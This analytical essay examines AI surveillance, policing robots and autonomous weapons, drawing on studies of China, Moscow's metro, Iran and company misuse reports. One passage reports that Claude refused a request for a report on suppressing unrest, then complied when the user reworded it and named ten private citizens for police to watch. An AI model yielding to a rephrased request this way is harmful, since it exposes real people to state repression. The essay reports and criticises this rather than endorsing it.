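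The base rate is also why AI is better at confirming a suspicion than at producing one. If the police already think there is a 50% chance that a man wrote a leaflet, and a test of the same accuracy identifies him as the author, that chance rises to 99%. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well on known suspects, and they consider searching a whole population a different kind of task. The difference looks more like one of degree, because each new piece of evidence brings a stranger somewhat closer to being a suspect, and AI makes evidence easier to gather.

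A list that is 99% wrong can still save a great deal of work. If an officer can check ten people a day, 100 officers need about ten days to check 10,098 names, compared with 1,000 days to check all one million people. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that human checking creates a bottleneck, which is true if the system produces a new list every day.

The government also decides what counts as a threat, which helps set the base rate. If it looks for a trait that 200,000 of the million people have, such as regular prayer, the same test flags 198,000 of them and 8,000 others, so 96% of its flags are right. The leaked Xinjiang list includes people whom officials detained for studying the Quran, visiting Turkey or using Skype. Many of those flags were correct by the government's own criteria, even though the people were harmless.

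### More tests

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, but a government can make its flags more accurate by testing people more than once. Suppose it gives everyone who fails the first test a second one that is equally accurate and fully independent, so that a harmless person who failed the first is no more likely than other harmless people to fail the second. The second test leaves 98 threats and 100 harmless people, so about half the flags are right. A third such test leaves 97 threats and one harmless person, so about 99% are right.

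Real tests are rarely that independent. Ms T's calls with her sister might make her look suspicious in her phone records, messages and bank transfers, all for one innocent reason. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 false positives have a similar innocent explanation and fail every test, while the tests are independent for everyone else. The table compares the two cases.

| Tests failed | Threats flagged | Harmless people flagged if tests are independent | Share right | Harmless people flagged if 1,000 fail every test | Share right |
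|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 50% | 1,090 | 8% |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 99% | 1,001 | 9% |

Because the tests share errors, a fourth or fifth would hardly help. The government would need a different kind of evidence, such as a report from an informer who knows the family.

A human check could supply that if the person doing it uses some judgement. A Xinjiang official told Human Rights Watch that there were too many checks to do them all seriously. If the platform had lost track of a villager, officers would ask him whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they would record that all was well. In Gaza, according to +972 Magazine, soldiers gave little more than a "rubber stamp" to the output of Lavender, a system for choosing bombing targets, although the army knew that it was wrong about 10% of the time.

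Lermen and colleagues offer some evidence that AI can identify targets even when they are rare. They gave a version of their system 5,000 Reddit profiles that had a true match among 10,000 candidates and another 5,000 that had none. From the error rates, they calculated that if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find about 9% of the matches. 90% of its guesses would be right, because it would decline to guess in most cases.

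That result is less secure than it sounds. For 90% of the guesses to be right at such a low base rate, the system can wrongly match at most about one in a million profiles that have no true match. The experiment had only 5,000 such profiles, so the system must have made no false matches at that setting. But a system that wrongly matched one in 5,000 would also make no false matches in more than a third of such experiments, and at that base rate fewer than 5% of its guesses would be right. The experiment shows that AI can be very selective, but it is too small to show that AI has overcome the base-rate problem.

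Researchers can check whether two accounts belong to the same person, but nobody can tell whether a quiet shopkeeper would have joined an uprising, especially after the police have interned him. If officials record him as an extremist anyway, and engineers train the next system on those records, it will flag more people like him. Better AI can't correct this without a reliable record of who was really a threat.

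### Evasion and false records

People also change their behaviour once they know what the system flags. They use coded words, leave their phones at home or move from public posts to private chats. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a model trained on last month's behaviour soon goes out of date.

The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested a related problem, in which frightened citizens leave little for a censorship system to learn from. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a real company's model for detecting political sensitivity. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises. Adding more censored data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts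 from Twitter helped considerably, because people there wrote what users in China would not.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist, doubts that foreign data can fully make up the difference, because people inside China use puns and slang that rarely appear abroad. Law advises Chinese speakers on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors have fewer coded phrases to learn from. But general-purpose language models have already learned from a lot of uncensored text, so this problem may affect them less than it affected the model Yang tested.

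People who disguise their messages to evade censors may also confuse their intended readers, and those who use private chats reach fewer people than they would with a public post. Trying to hide can also look suspicious. The Xinjiang list includes people whom officials detained for "switching off their phone repeatedly" or using a phone number registered to someone else. Rules like these catch some people who are evading surveillance, but also people whose phones are borrowed or have old batteries.

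Officials distort the data as well. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials hide trouble when their superiors want stability and exaggerate it when their superiors want vigilance, while companies selling the software overstate its accuracy. The Xinjiang official described both kinds of distortion, saying that officers faked checks and that police filled quotas by arresting drunkards, lazy people and quarrelling neighbours as extremists.

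A reader of Farrell's article objected that the Chinese government has survived since 1949 on informers and local reports, and may not need especially good data. This fairly answers anyone who expects bad data to bring the government down, and is also a reason to doubt that AI has made such governments much better informed.

### A regime that accepts mistakes

All of this matters less if the government doesn't mind punishing harmless people. Under the bulletins from Xinjiang, officials were to detain anyone they couldn't clear of suspicion. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the number of arrests the models made possible was a more pressing issue in the West Bank than their accuracy. One said that sometimes a commander "wants 100 arrests per month".

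Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that false positives build up grievances, overwhelm the security services and teach people that obedience won't keep them safe. But obedience stops being the safer choice only when arrests become close to random, as they did when the Xinjiang police had quotas to fill. In the example of the million people, 99% of the flags are wrong, but obedience is still much safer because a harmless person has a 1% chance of being flagged and a real opponent has a 99% chance.

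Backlash also depends on who suffers the mistakes. When they affect the majority, as with China's covid health codes, many people share the grievance and the government may have to retreat. A government can make many mistakes without losing much support if they affect a minority that most citizens distrust or rarely meet. The people it wrongs may be furious, but it also watches them most closely.

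### Fear of being watched

Surveillance can deter people even when it detects very little. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a round prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time, so all of them had to behave as if he were watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian think authoritarian governments benefit in the same way when they and their suppliers present AI as all-seeing, because people then censor themselves and the state does not have to find them.

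Deterrence depends on how likely people think punishment is. Suppose a woman values putting up a leaflet at 1 and would lose 20 if the police caught her. She stays at home if she thinks the chance of being caught is above 5%, even if the true chance is 1%. Uncertainty about the rules can add to the fear. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who studies Chinese surveillance, told ICIJ that part of the terror in Xinjiang was that "you don't know when you're not OK".

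Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff" and argue that it creates later risks for rulers. People who pretend to be loyal hide their discontent from the government as well as from one another, so rulers may mistake fear for support. Once people see the system fail, as when Iranian women defied the cameras meant to enforce the dress code, they may lose their fear quickly and discover how many others were pretending.

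The point about hidden discontent is convincing, and it fits Yang's finding that censorship models do worst in a crisis. The prediction that the bluff will collapse is weaker. Anastasopoulos and Lian support it partly with research showing that people trust an algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes, but that research is about whether people rely on an algorithm's advice, not whether they fear the police who use it. A government can also make up for a lower chance of detection with a harsher penalty. If the woman with the leaflet comes to believe her chance of being caught is only 2%, a penalty above 50 will still keep her at home.

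## What has AI surveillance done to protest and dissent so far?

The best evidence on whether surveillance reduces protest comes from China, because its cities and counties acquired the same technology at different times and researchers can compare them. Most of this evidence concerns cameras and facial recognition that police bought before 2020. There is much less evidence on language models, which came later.

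### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below provinces, quarter by quarter. It uses records of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports. It also uses 28,023 contracts between makers of facial recognition and police or other public security agencies, taken from the finance ministry's register of government purchases.

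Police in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Something else, such as a booming local economy, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest that the weather had helped to cause. When people are protesting elsewhere in the country, thunder or heavy rain can affect whether a crowd gathers in a particular city, but it has no other obvious effect on how much software the police buy. Weather-related unrest led to a larger increase in purchases, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

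It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy facial recognition where they have had trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused protests. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that favours protest produced less of it in prefectures where the police already owned a lot of facial recognition. Leaving out the adjustments for local conditions, their basic estimate is roughly

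unrest = 0.92W − 0.01A − 0.23WA

where W is how favourable the weather is to protest, A is the police's existing stock of facial recognition, and everything is in standard deviations from the average. If the stock is average (A = 0), weather one standard deviation more favourable raises unrest by 0.92, or about 17 events in a quarter. If the stock is one standard deviation higher (A = 1), the same weather raises unrest by only 0.69, or about 13 events. Facial recognition therefore removes about a quarter of the weather's effect. (These numbers of events are large because a few prefectures have a great deal of unrest. The average is 2.4 events a quarter.)

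Surveillance cameras alone did not reduce the weather's effect on protest, but a large stock of both cameras and facial recognition removed more than half of it. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies made no clear difference. If buying new technology were simply a sign of a well-run local government, those purchases should also have been associated with fewer protests.

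However, the police did not buy facial recognition at random, and forces that bought a lot of it may have become harsher in ways the researchers could not measure. The basic result is also only marginally statistically significant, though it becomes significant once they adjust for population.

The equation also suggests that in average weather (W = 0), an extra standard deviation of facial recognition lowers unrest by only about 0.15 events a quarter, or 6% of the average. With all the adjustments for local conditions, the reduction is under 2% and could easily be zero. These figures probably understate the effect, because police buy the software where they expect trouble. Still, the study gives much better evidence that facial recognition dampens flare-ups than that it lowers total unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

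They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the idea that AI lets a government watch people with less labour, although a force can hire fewer officers without shrinking. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, the AI companies had produced about 49% more software, some of it for commercial customers.

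### More arrests and less welfare

Protest could fall because people are afraid or because the police have locked up the organisers. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) studies the second possibility. In Xu's theory, rulers who can't tell determined opponents from mildly discontented citizens have to buy everyone's goodwill with welfare and public services. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, it is cheaper for rulers to jail them and spend less on everyone else.

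Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring and later added street cameras. Counties acquired the systems at different times, so Xu used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in counties that had a working system with the change over the same years in counties that did not. The method is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the systems. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups had followed similar trends before the systems arrived.

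After the first phase, counties with a completed system spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, or 3.6% more by a more cautious method. Their welfare spending grew more slowly than other counties' did.

The second phase put cameras into about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political arrests using a US congressional commission's database of prisoners, which has 4,531 usable entries for 2006 to 2017. Pilot counties arrested about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties. The average was 0.13, so the cameras nearly doubled political arrests.

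That is still only one extra arrest per county every ten years, or about 60 a year across all the pilot counties. These arrests could matter a good deal if those 60 people would have organised others, and 82% of the recorded detentions were for things like association, speech and spreading information. But Xu measured arrests and spending, so the study does not show how many protests failed to happen as a result.

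The second phase is more convincing than the first. Xu identified the early finishers of the first phase from awards that the ministry gave to about 40 police bureaus, and keen or well-funded bureaus might have spent more anyway. In the second phase, the ministry spread the pilots fairly evenly across the provinces, and past arrests did not predict which counties it chose. The database relies on names that human rights groups have collected, so it misses people, but this would distort the result only if the cameras changed how many it missed.

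By 2017 the gap in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already jailed most of the active dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. The data do not show which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether the change was a success or a failure for the government.

### Newer studies and the trouble with counting protests

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), a conference paper, uses far more data than either of these studies. The researchers ran image-recognition software over 8.2 million street-view photographs to map China's cameras, then matched the map to 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras without facial recognition made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests, but they reduced protest within about 200 metres of the most heavily watched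 spots and may have pushed some of it a street or two away.

The city-level result agrees with Beraja and colleagues' finding that cameras do little by themselves. People can avoid a visible camera, but police can use facial recognition to identify protesters and visit them before the next protest. The result is only a correlation, though, and cities that buy facial recognition probably differ from other cities in many ways.

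Surveillance may also change the behaviour of people whom the police never visit. Xu (2022) found that digital surveillance deters Chinese citizens from taking part in politics, based on an experiment, a national survey and a study of the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. Xu adds that such surveillance can spread quickly because it is unintrusive and so meets little resistance. But the deterrent may wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of disobeying.

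Public tolerance of AI surveillance extends beyond China. Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* describes a survey of 1,000 Americans about a hypothetical system that would combine facial recognition with government databases. About 41% approved even when told that it could identify people at an unauthorised protest, the lowest share in the five countries surveyed. Approval was 51% among those over 60 and 33% among those under 30. Karpa reports that American immigration agents now scan faces in the street and that the government uses location data to track protesters, but he does not estimate how many people this has deterred from protesting.

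Recorded dissent in China has kept rising despite surveillance, according to PRIO, which relies on the China Dissent Monitor run by the American organisation Freedom House. By the monitor's issue for late 2025, Freedom House had logged 14,347 cases since June 2022, and protests over unpaid wages were up by 60% in the months before the 2026 Lunar New Year. Surveillance has not ended protest, but, as PRIO accepts, there might have been more protests without it, so the figures don't show that it has failed.

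Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counts 846 protests for April to June, down 45% on the year before. Freedom House thinks that heavier censorship explains much of the fall. It had earlier checked 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, a Chinese video app, and found that two-thirds had disappeared. If the monitor used to find half of all protests and now finds just over a quarter, its count would drop by 45% even with no change in the number of protests.

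Censorship could also distort the statistical studies. If the cities that buy facial recognition are also better at deleting videos, fewer of their protests will appear in the data even if just as many take place. Beraja and colleagues considered this and found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors presumably treat differently. They also found similar numbers of events in other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. These checks make the problem less likely in their data, which ends in 2020, but they do not apply to counts from 2026, after censorship became much heavier.

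### Known people

According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, the policing platform in Xinjiang used advanced image recognition, including software meant to identify Uyghurs, but simple rules determined whom the police detained. The leaked detention records don't show how much unrest the software prevented, because the region's checkpoints and camps may also have prevented some.

Officials in Henan province needed even less sophisticated technology. During the pandemic, a health code on each person's phone turned green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine its owner to home. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at several rural banks, depositors tried to get their money back. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them from travelling to protest, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount. The officials did not have to predict who might cause trouble, because they could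 use a system that already controlled everyone's movements against a list of the banks' customers.

Moscow's metro introduced its facial recognition system, Sfera, as a convenient way to pay fares. *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Many past protesters said officers arrested them shortly before big public holidays, when they had no protest planned. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services from its limits.

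One passenger, Nikolay Glukhin, held a one-man demonstration in 2019 and went to court after the metro's cameras identified him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violated his right to privacy. The court could still hear his case because he had complained before Russia left its jurisdiction in September 2022. The judgment sets a precedent for the countries still under that jurisdiction, but Russia no longer accepts the court's authority.

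Glukhin's case shows that the system can find a single peaceful protester in a large city, and the holiday arrests suggest that the police continue to monitor such people afterwards. Neither shows that facial recognition is why Moscow has so few protests. Russia punishes dissent in many other ways, and 141 detentions is a small number for a city that size.

### Language models and exiles

Companies that run language models can see some of what their users do, so their reports can give outsiders an unusual view of surveillance work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts that the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which it links to governments or their contractors. Anthropic makes the Claude models and has an interest in appearing vigilant, which is a reason to read the report with some care, though it also admits failures.

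In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. Such a project would once have needed a team of engineers. The system can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order, although Malian law requires one for some of these records. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system still runs because it uses another model on the state's own computers.

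In China, AI mostly reduced the number of analysts needed. An office that gathered intelligence on religious groups once employed several teams. Anthropic says a single office using an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The dossiers had a section for anything that could be used as leverage against the person.

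Many of the targets in the report live abroad. A Chinese state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on exiles. It also asked Claude about the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Another operator, working in Chinese, tried to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages and translated the replies. The operator also planned a campaign to discredit exiled Uyghur journalists.

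Exiles are beyond the reach of their home country's police, but their relatives often aren't. The operator in the Syrian case looked for people with family still in Xinjiang, and Anthropic points out that only China's domestic security services could use that leverage. The model can help find an exile and write to him in his own language, but the threat still depends on officers who can reach his family.

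Two Iranian units, which Anthropic links to the country's paramilitary and domestic security agencies, used 16 accounts between them. One belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It analysed 155,216 tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition and exile accounts.

Claude refused to write explicit profiles or propaganda for the Iranian units, but it helped them build many of their surveillance tools. In a Chinese case, it refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, then gave way when the user asked again in a different way and named ten private citizens for the police to intercept, summon or watch.

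The report mostly describes what the operators produced and seldom what happened to the people in the files. OpenAI's account of the plan to track Uyghurs' journeys has the same gap. It is also not always clear that governments ran these operations themselves. Axios headlined its story *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), but Anthropic thinks some of the operators were contractors, and in the Syrian case it has low confidence even in that.

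Companies also report only the misuse they detect on their own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, warns that more sophisticated users may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. The Malian system already runs on a model that Anthropic can't monitor. The number of published cases is therefore a poor measure of how common this surveillance is, and those cases probably overrepresent careless users.

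### When protest becomes massive

China's health codes were meant to control the movements of the whole population, and for nearly three years they largely did. In November 2022, protests against the covid restrictions broke out across the country. People held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor. On 7 December the government lifted most of the restrictions. Their economic cost had also been rising, so the protests may not have been the only reason. The police then detained or pressured some of the protesters individually.

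Iran's government installed AI cameras after the protests of 2022, but they failed to make many women cover their hair. In January 2026, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and bringing in foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand", which is an estimate. They treat the uprising as a failure of technological control. That judgment is slightly unfair because the cameras were meant to enforce a dress code, but the government did rely on armed people to clear the streets.

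Facial recognition can dampen unrest in a Chinese city yet make little difference in an uprising, probably because of the number of people involved. Suppose the police can arrest 500 people a day. If 50 organisers are planning a march, a system that identifies them lets the police arrest them all in a morning, and the march may never happen. If a million people are already in the street, the police would need more than five years to arrest everyone, even with a perfect list of names.

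AI clearly helps governments go after people they already know about, as the Moscow arrests show. There is also fairly good evidence from China that it reduces some protest, mostly by limiting sudden outbreaks. But it has not replaced violence. When a crowd is too large to arrest, a government can wait, give way or use force, and in Iran human beings still did the killing.

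## How far can robots and drones take over physical coercion?

Police and soldiers watch places, block people's way, arrest people, clear streets by force (as Iranian forces did in January 2026) and sometimes kill. By late 2026, machines do a growing share of the watching and, in some wars, much of the killing, but people still do almost all of the blocking, arresting and clearing of streets.

### Watching

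American police increasingly respond to emergency calls by sending a drone ahead of any officer. The drone flies from a fixed station and streams video of the scene. *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (Lipton, 2026) reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had the federal waivers they need to run such a programme. The regulator simplified the process in April 2025 and issued more waivers over the next ten months than in the previous seven years. Fewer programmes are probably running, because a waiver only allows an agency to start one.

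Orlando's police already use drones routinely. They flew them more than 900 times between October 2025 and June 2026, or three to four times a day, according to Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026). Other figures are promises about performance. FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026) reports that officials in Tucson expect a drone to reach a scene in two or three minutes. A manufacturer quoted in DroneXL's *Forsyth County Sheriff Builds First U.S. A2Z AirDock Drone Network* (2026) says that three stations let a North Carolina sheriff cover up to 200 square miles.

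Cities can refuse drones. In July 2026, the Minneapolis council rejected a free 75-day drone trial on a tied vote after residents sent in 165 pages of testimony, according to sUAS News' *'Eyes in the sky'* (2026).

China is still testing robot traffic officers. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a wheeled robot 1.88 metres tall that spots cyclists without helmets and politely warns them. Its maker, SUPCON, had 15 in Hangzhou and nearly 50 across about eight cities. SUPCON says the Hangzhou robots gave more than 170,000 warnings in about three months and that their accuracy exceeds 95%, but Reuters could not verify its figures on warnings. If one warning in 20 were wrong, about 8,500 would have been mistaken. A mistaken reminder does little harm, but the same error rate would be far more serious if the robots made arrests.

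Some of the other Chinese appearances are closer to publicity. A humanoid made by another company patrolled the Hangzhou Marathon in November, according to Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, written for the state-run Global Times. The numbers are small, but not because robots are scarce. The Chinese firm Unitree alone shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Tao and Zhang (2026), in *From the stage to the shop floor*.

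### Blocking, dispersing and arresting

Machines can block people's movement where everyone has to pass through a gate. The officials in Henan who turned bank customers' health codes red kept them from travelling without physically restraining anyone. Blocking people is much harder on an open street. The Hangzhou robots cannot detain a cyclist who ignores them, and enforcement stays with human officers (Popa, 2026, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). A few police forces, including New York's, own four-legged robots but mainly use them to carry cameras into places that may be dangerous for officers.

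Drones can already help disperse crowds. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, and Indian police did the same to protesting farmers in 2024. People flew those drones and chose where to drop the gas. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, a South African firm tried to sell mining companies facing strikes a drone that fires plastic munitions.

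Deciding when to use force on a crowd would be harder to automate. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that under international standards, police may use force only when necessary and in proportion to the threat, and may kill only as a last resort to protect life. These judgements are difficult at protests, where people may push and shove without being violent, wear masks or helmets to make a point, or defend themselves against counter-protesters. A system trained to recognise fighting might not be able to identify who started it.

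Arrest is the least automated of these jobs, and an officer still has to handcuff the suspect. Police do use remotely operated robots against armed suspects barricaded in buildings. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, described robots that use less-lethal force to drive such people into the open, according to Police Magazine (2024).

### Why killing is easier to automate than arrest

To kill someone, a drone only has to find the person and get close enough. It can destroy itself in the attack, and if it misses, the operator can send another. A robot making an arrest would have to hold a struggling person firmly enough to prevent escape but gently enough to avoid serious injury. It would also have to notice when the person gave up or could not breathe. Then somebody has to search the prisoner, drive them to a cell and guard them, perhaps for years.

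Russia and Ukraine both use armed drones every day. Human Rights Watch (2025) wrote that developers were building more autonomy into weapons for Ukraine, though people still made the final decision on each attack. It also cited a United Nations report that loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, had "hunted down" fighters in Libya. Some missile defence systems have been partly autonomous for years, but only against a narrow range of targets.

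The rules may be loosening too. A US Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

A force that can only watch or kill can't do most of what policing involves, such as turning people back, breaking up a meeting or holding someone overnight. A government could hardly threaten to kill everyone who breaks a curfew, and carrying out the threat might start the uprising it feared. It could fill part of the gap without robots, by cutting people off from travel, money or work, but it would still need police officers for the rest.

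This limits everyday repression more than it limits massacres. Soldiers are most likely to refuse when a ruler orders them to fire on a crowd, and killing is the task that machines do best. A ruler could therefore use human police for ordinary arrests and keep armed drones in case the army refuses to shoot. He might not even have to use the drones. The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted by Human Rights Watch, argues that the threat of automated violence could keep people from protesting, just as fear of the police and army often does now.

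### How many people would a robot force need?

An invented example gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose a government has 1,000 machines on patrol, with one operator for every 10 machines and one technician for every 25. Each shift needs 100 operators and 40 technicians, or 140 people. In general, if M is the number of machines, p the number each operator can handle and t the number each technician can maintain, then

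people per shift = M/p + M/t

The table keeps the technicians at one per 25 and varies the operators.

| Machines per operator | Operators | Technicians | People per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

With one operator per machine, the force saves no labour compared with 1,000 officers on foot. Beyond about 50 machines per operator, better autonomy hardly reduces the total staff, because most of those who remain are technicians. The government would then save more labour by building machines that break down less often.

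A week has 168 hours, so covering every hour with people who each work 40 hours takes 4.2 crews. That raises the number of people needed from 140 to 588, and from 50 to 210 in the last row. The government would also need spare machines to use while others charge, and more technicians to look after them.

None of these ratios comes from a real force. The small attack drones that became common in Ukraine each needed a pilot, which puts them in the first row. SUPCON says its traffic robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control while police monitor them from a central platform. That sounds more like the lower rows, but AsiaOne does not report how many staff support them. The robots also warn cyclists, a task much easier to automate than deciding whom to shoot.

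Making arrests quickly increases the number of people a government needs. Suppose the machines identify 100 people to arrest in each eight-hour shift, and each arrest takes two officers two hours. Each pair can make four arrests a shift, so the government needs 25 pairs, or 50 officers. For 500 arrests a shift, it needs 250 officers, which is more than the 140 people running the machines. It would also need guards for the prisoners.

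Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He has an interest here, since Anthropic had a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and benefits from a reputation for caution. For a force of 1,000 drones, his worry applies only if the machines are highly autonomous. If every drone needs a pilot, a ruler has to find more than 1,000 willing people for each shift. If one operator can control 100 drones, he needs only ten and could choose them all personally.

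### Decisions about armed police robots

In 2016 police in Dallas became the first to kill a suspect with a robot, which they used to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) mentions the case in reporting that San Francisco had allowed its own police to use robots this way. The city reversed the decision before the end of 2022 and became the first to ban its police from using deadly force through robots, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Both cities were deciding about machines under human control, and the robot in Dallas did not choose its target.

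Other American authorities have been more permissive, especially about weapons meant to injure or subdue. In 2015 North Dakota's legislators considered a complete ban on armed police drones, but after lobbying they allowed "less lethal" weapons. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a California bill against armed robots because it made no exception for the police. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* mentions a planned trial in Georgia of "less lethal" armed drones intended to stop school shootings. A bill in the US Senate, the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026, would cover police drones with non-lethal weapons such as tasers.

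Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many Americans are finding that no law protects them from armed police drones and robots. Less-lethal weapons are important for repression because they would begin to fill the gap between watching people and killing them. A drone with a taser still can't take anyone to a cell, but it can hold a person down until officers arrive or drive people out of a square.

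### Would machines use force with more restraint?

A machine can wait in situations where an officer who fears for his life may shoot too early, because losing the machine costs only money. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known version of this argument. He says a military robot could hold its fire when the target was uncertain because it would not need to defend itself. The office of Senator Jim Justice, who is promoting the taser bill, similarly argues that drones would protect officers, captives and the suspect.

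Human Rights Watch accepts that machines would not act out of fear or anger, but argues that they would also lack the "natural inhibition of humans not to kill or hurt fellow human beings", and that a robot may mistake frightened people's behavior for a threat. It also thinks machines are unlikely to be able to talk someone out of a standoff as a person could. That prediction is less convincing now that AI models can hold long spoken conversations, although a gunman might refuse to listen to one.

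Cheap machines may also lead police to intervene more often. Suppose officers face 1,000 standoffs a year and shoot someone in 2% of them, or 20. If machines halve that rate but police send them into 3,000 standoffs, shootings rise to 30. Police use of unarmed drones has expanded in a similar way. Police usually justify these drones by citing car crashes and armed suspects, but an analysis of Chula Vista, California, cited by EFF, found that many flights were for low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. Police might be more careful with armed drones, since shootings are investigated.

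The self-defence argument seems strong for a police force that answers to courts and wants to shoot fewer people. It fails for a ruler who wants a crowd shot, because machines built to obey him would carry out the order. Human inhibition is unreliable too. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that soldiers and police sometimes violate rights "egregiously", but some refuse to shoot.

### The United Nations talks

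Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

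The United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text shrank overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The Swiss hosts called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it (ICRC, 2026).

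Even a binding agreement might not apply to a government's use of robots against its own people. The convention's article on scope, as amended in 2001, excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". A new protocol could set a wider scope, but the drafts in Geneva were about clarifying humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for such a split by forbidding armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but letting police use it on crowds at home.

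Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers peacetime policing and bans autonomous weapons that target people. After talks at the UN General Assembly in May 2025, the group argued that the assembly was a better place to negotiate the treaty, partly because it can give more attention to human rights (Human Rights Watch, 2025). At least two dozen states outside the convention attended those talks.

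Human rights law already applies to the police. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote that fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". The committee can criticise a government that ignores this but cannot stop it.

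## How do companies control people without armed force?

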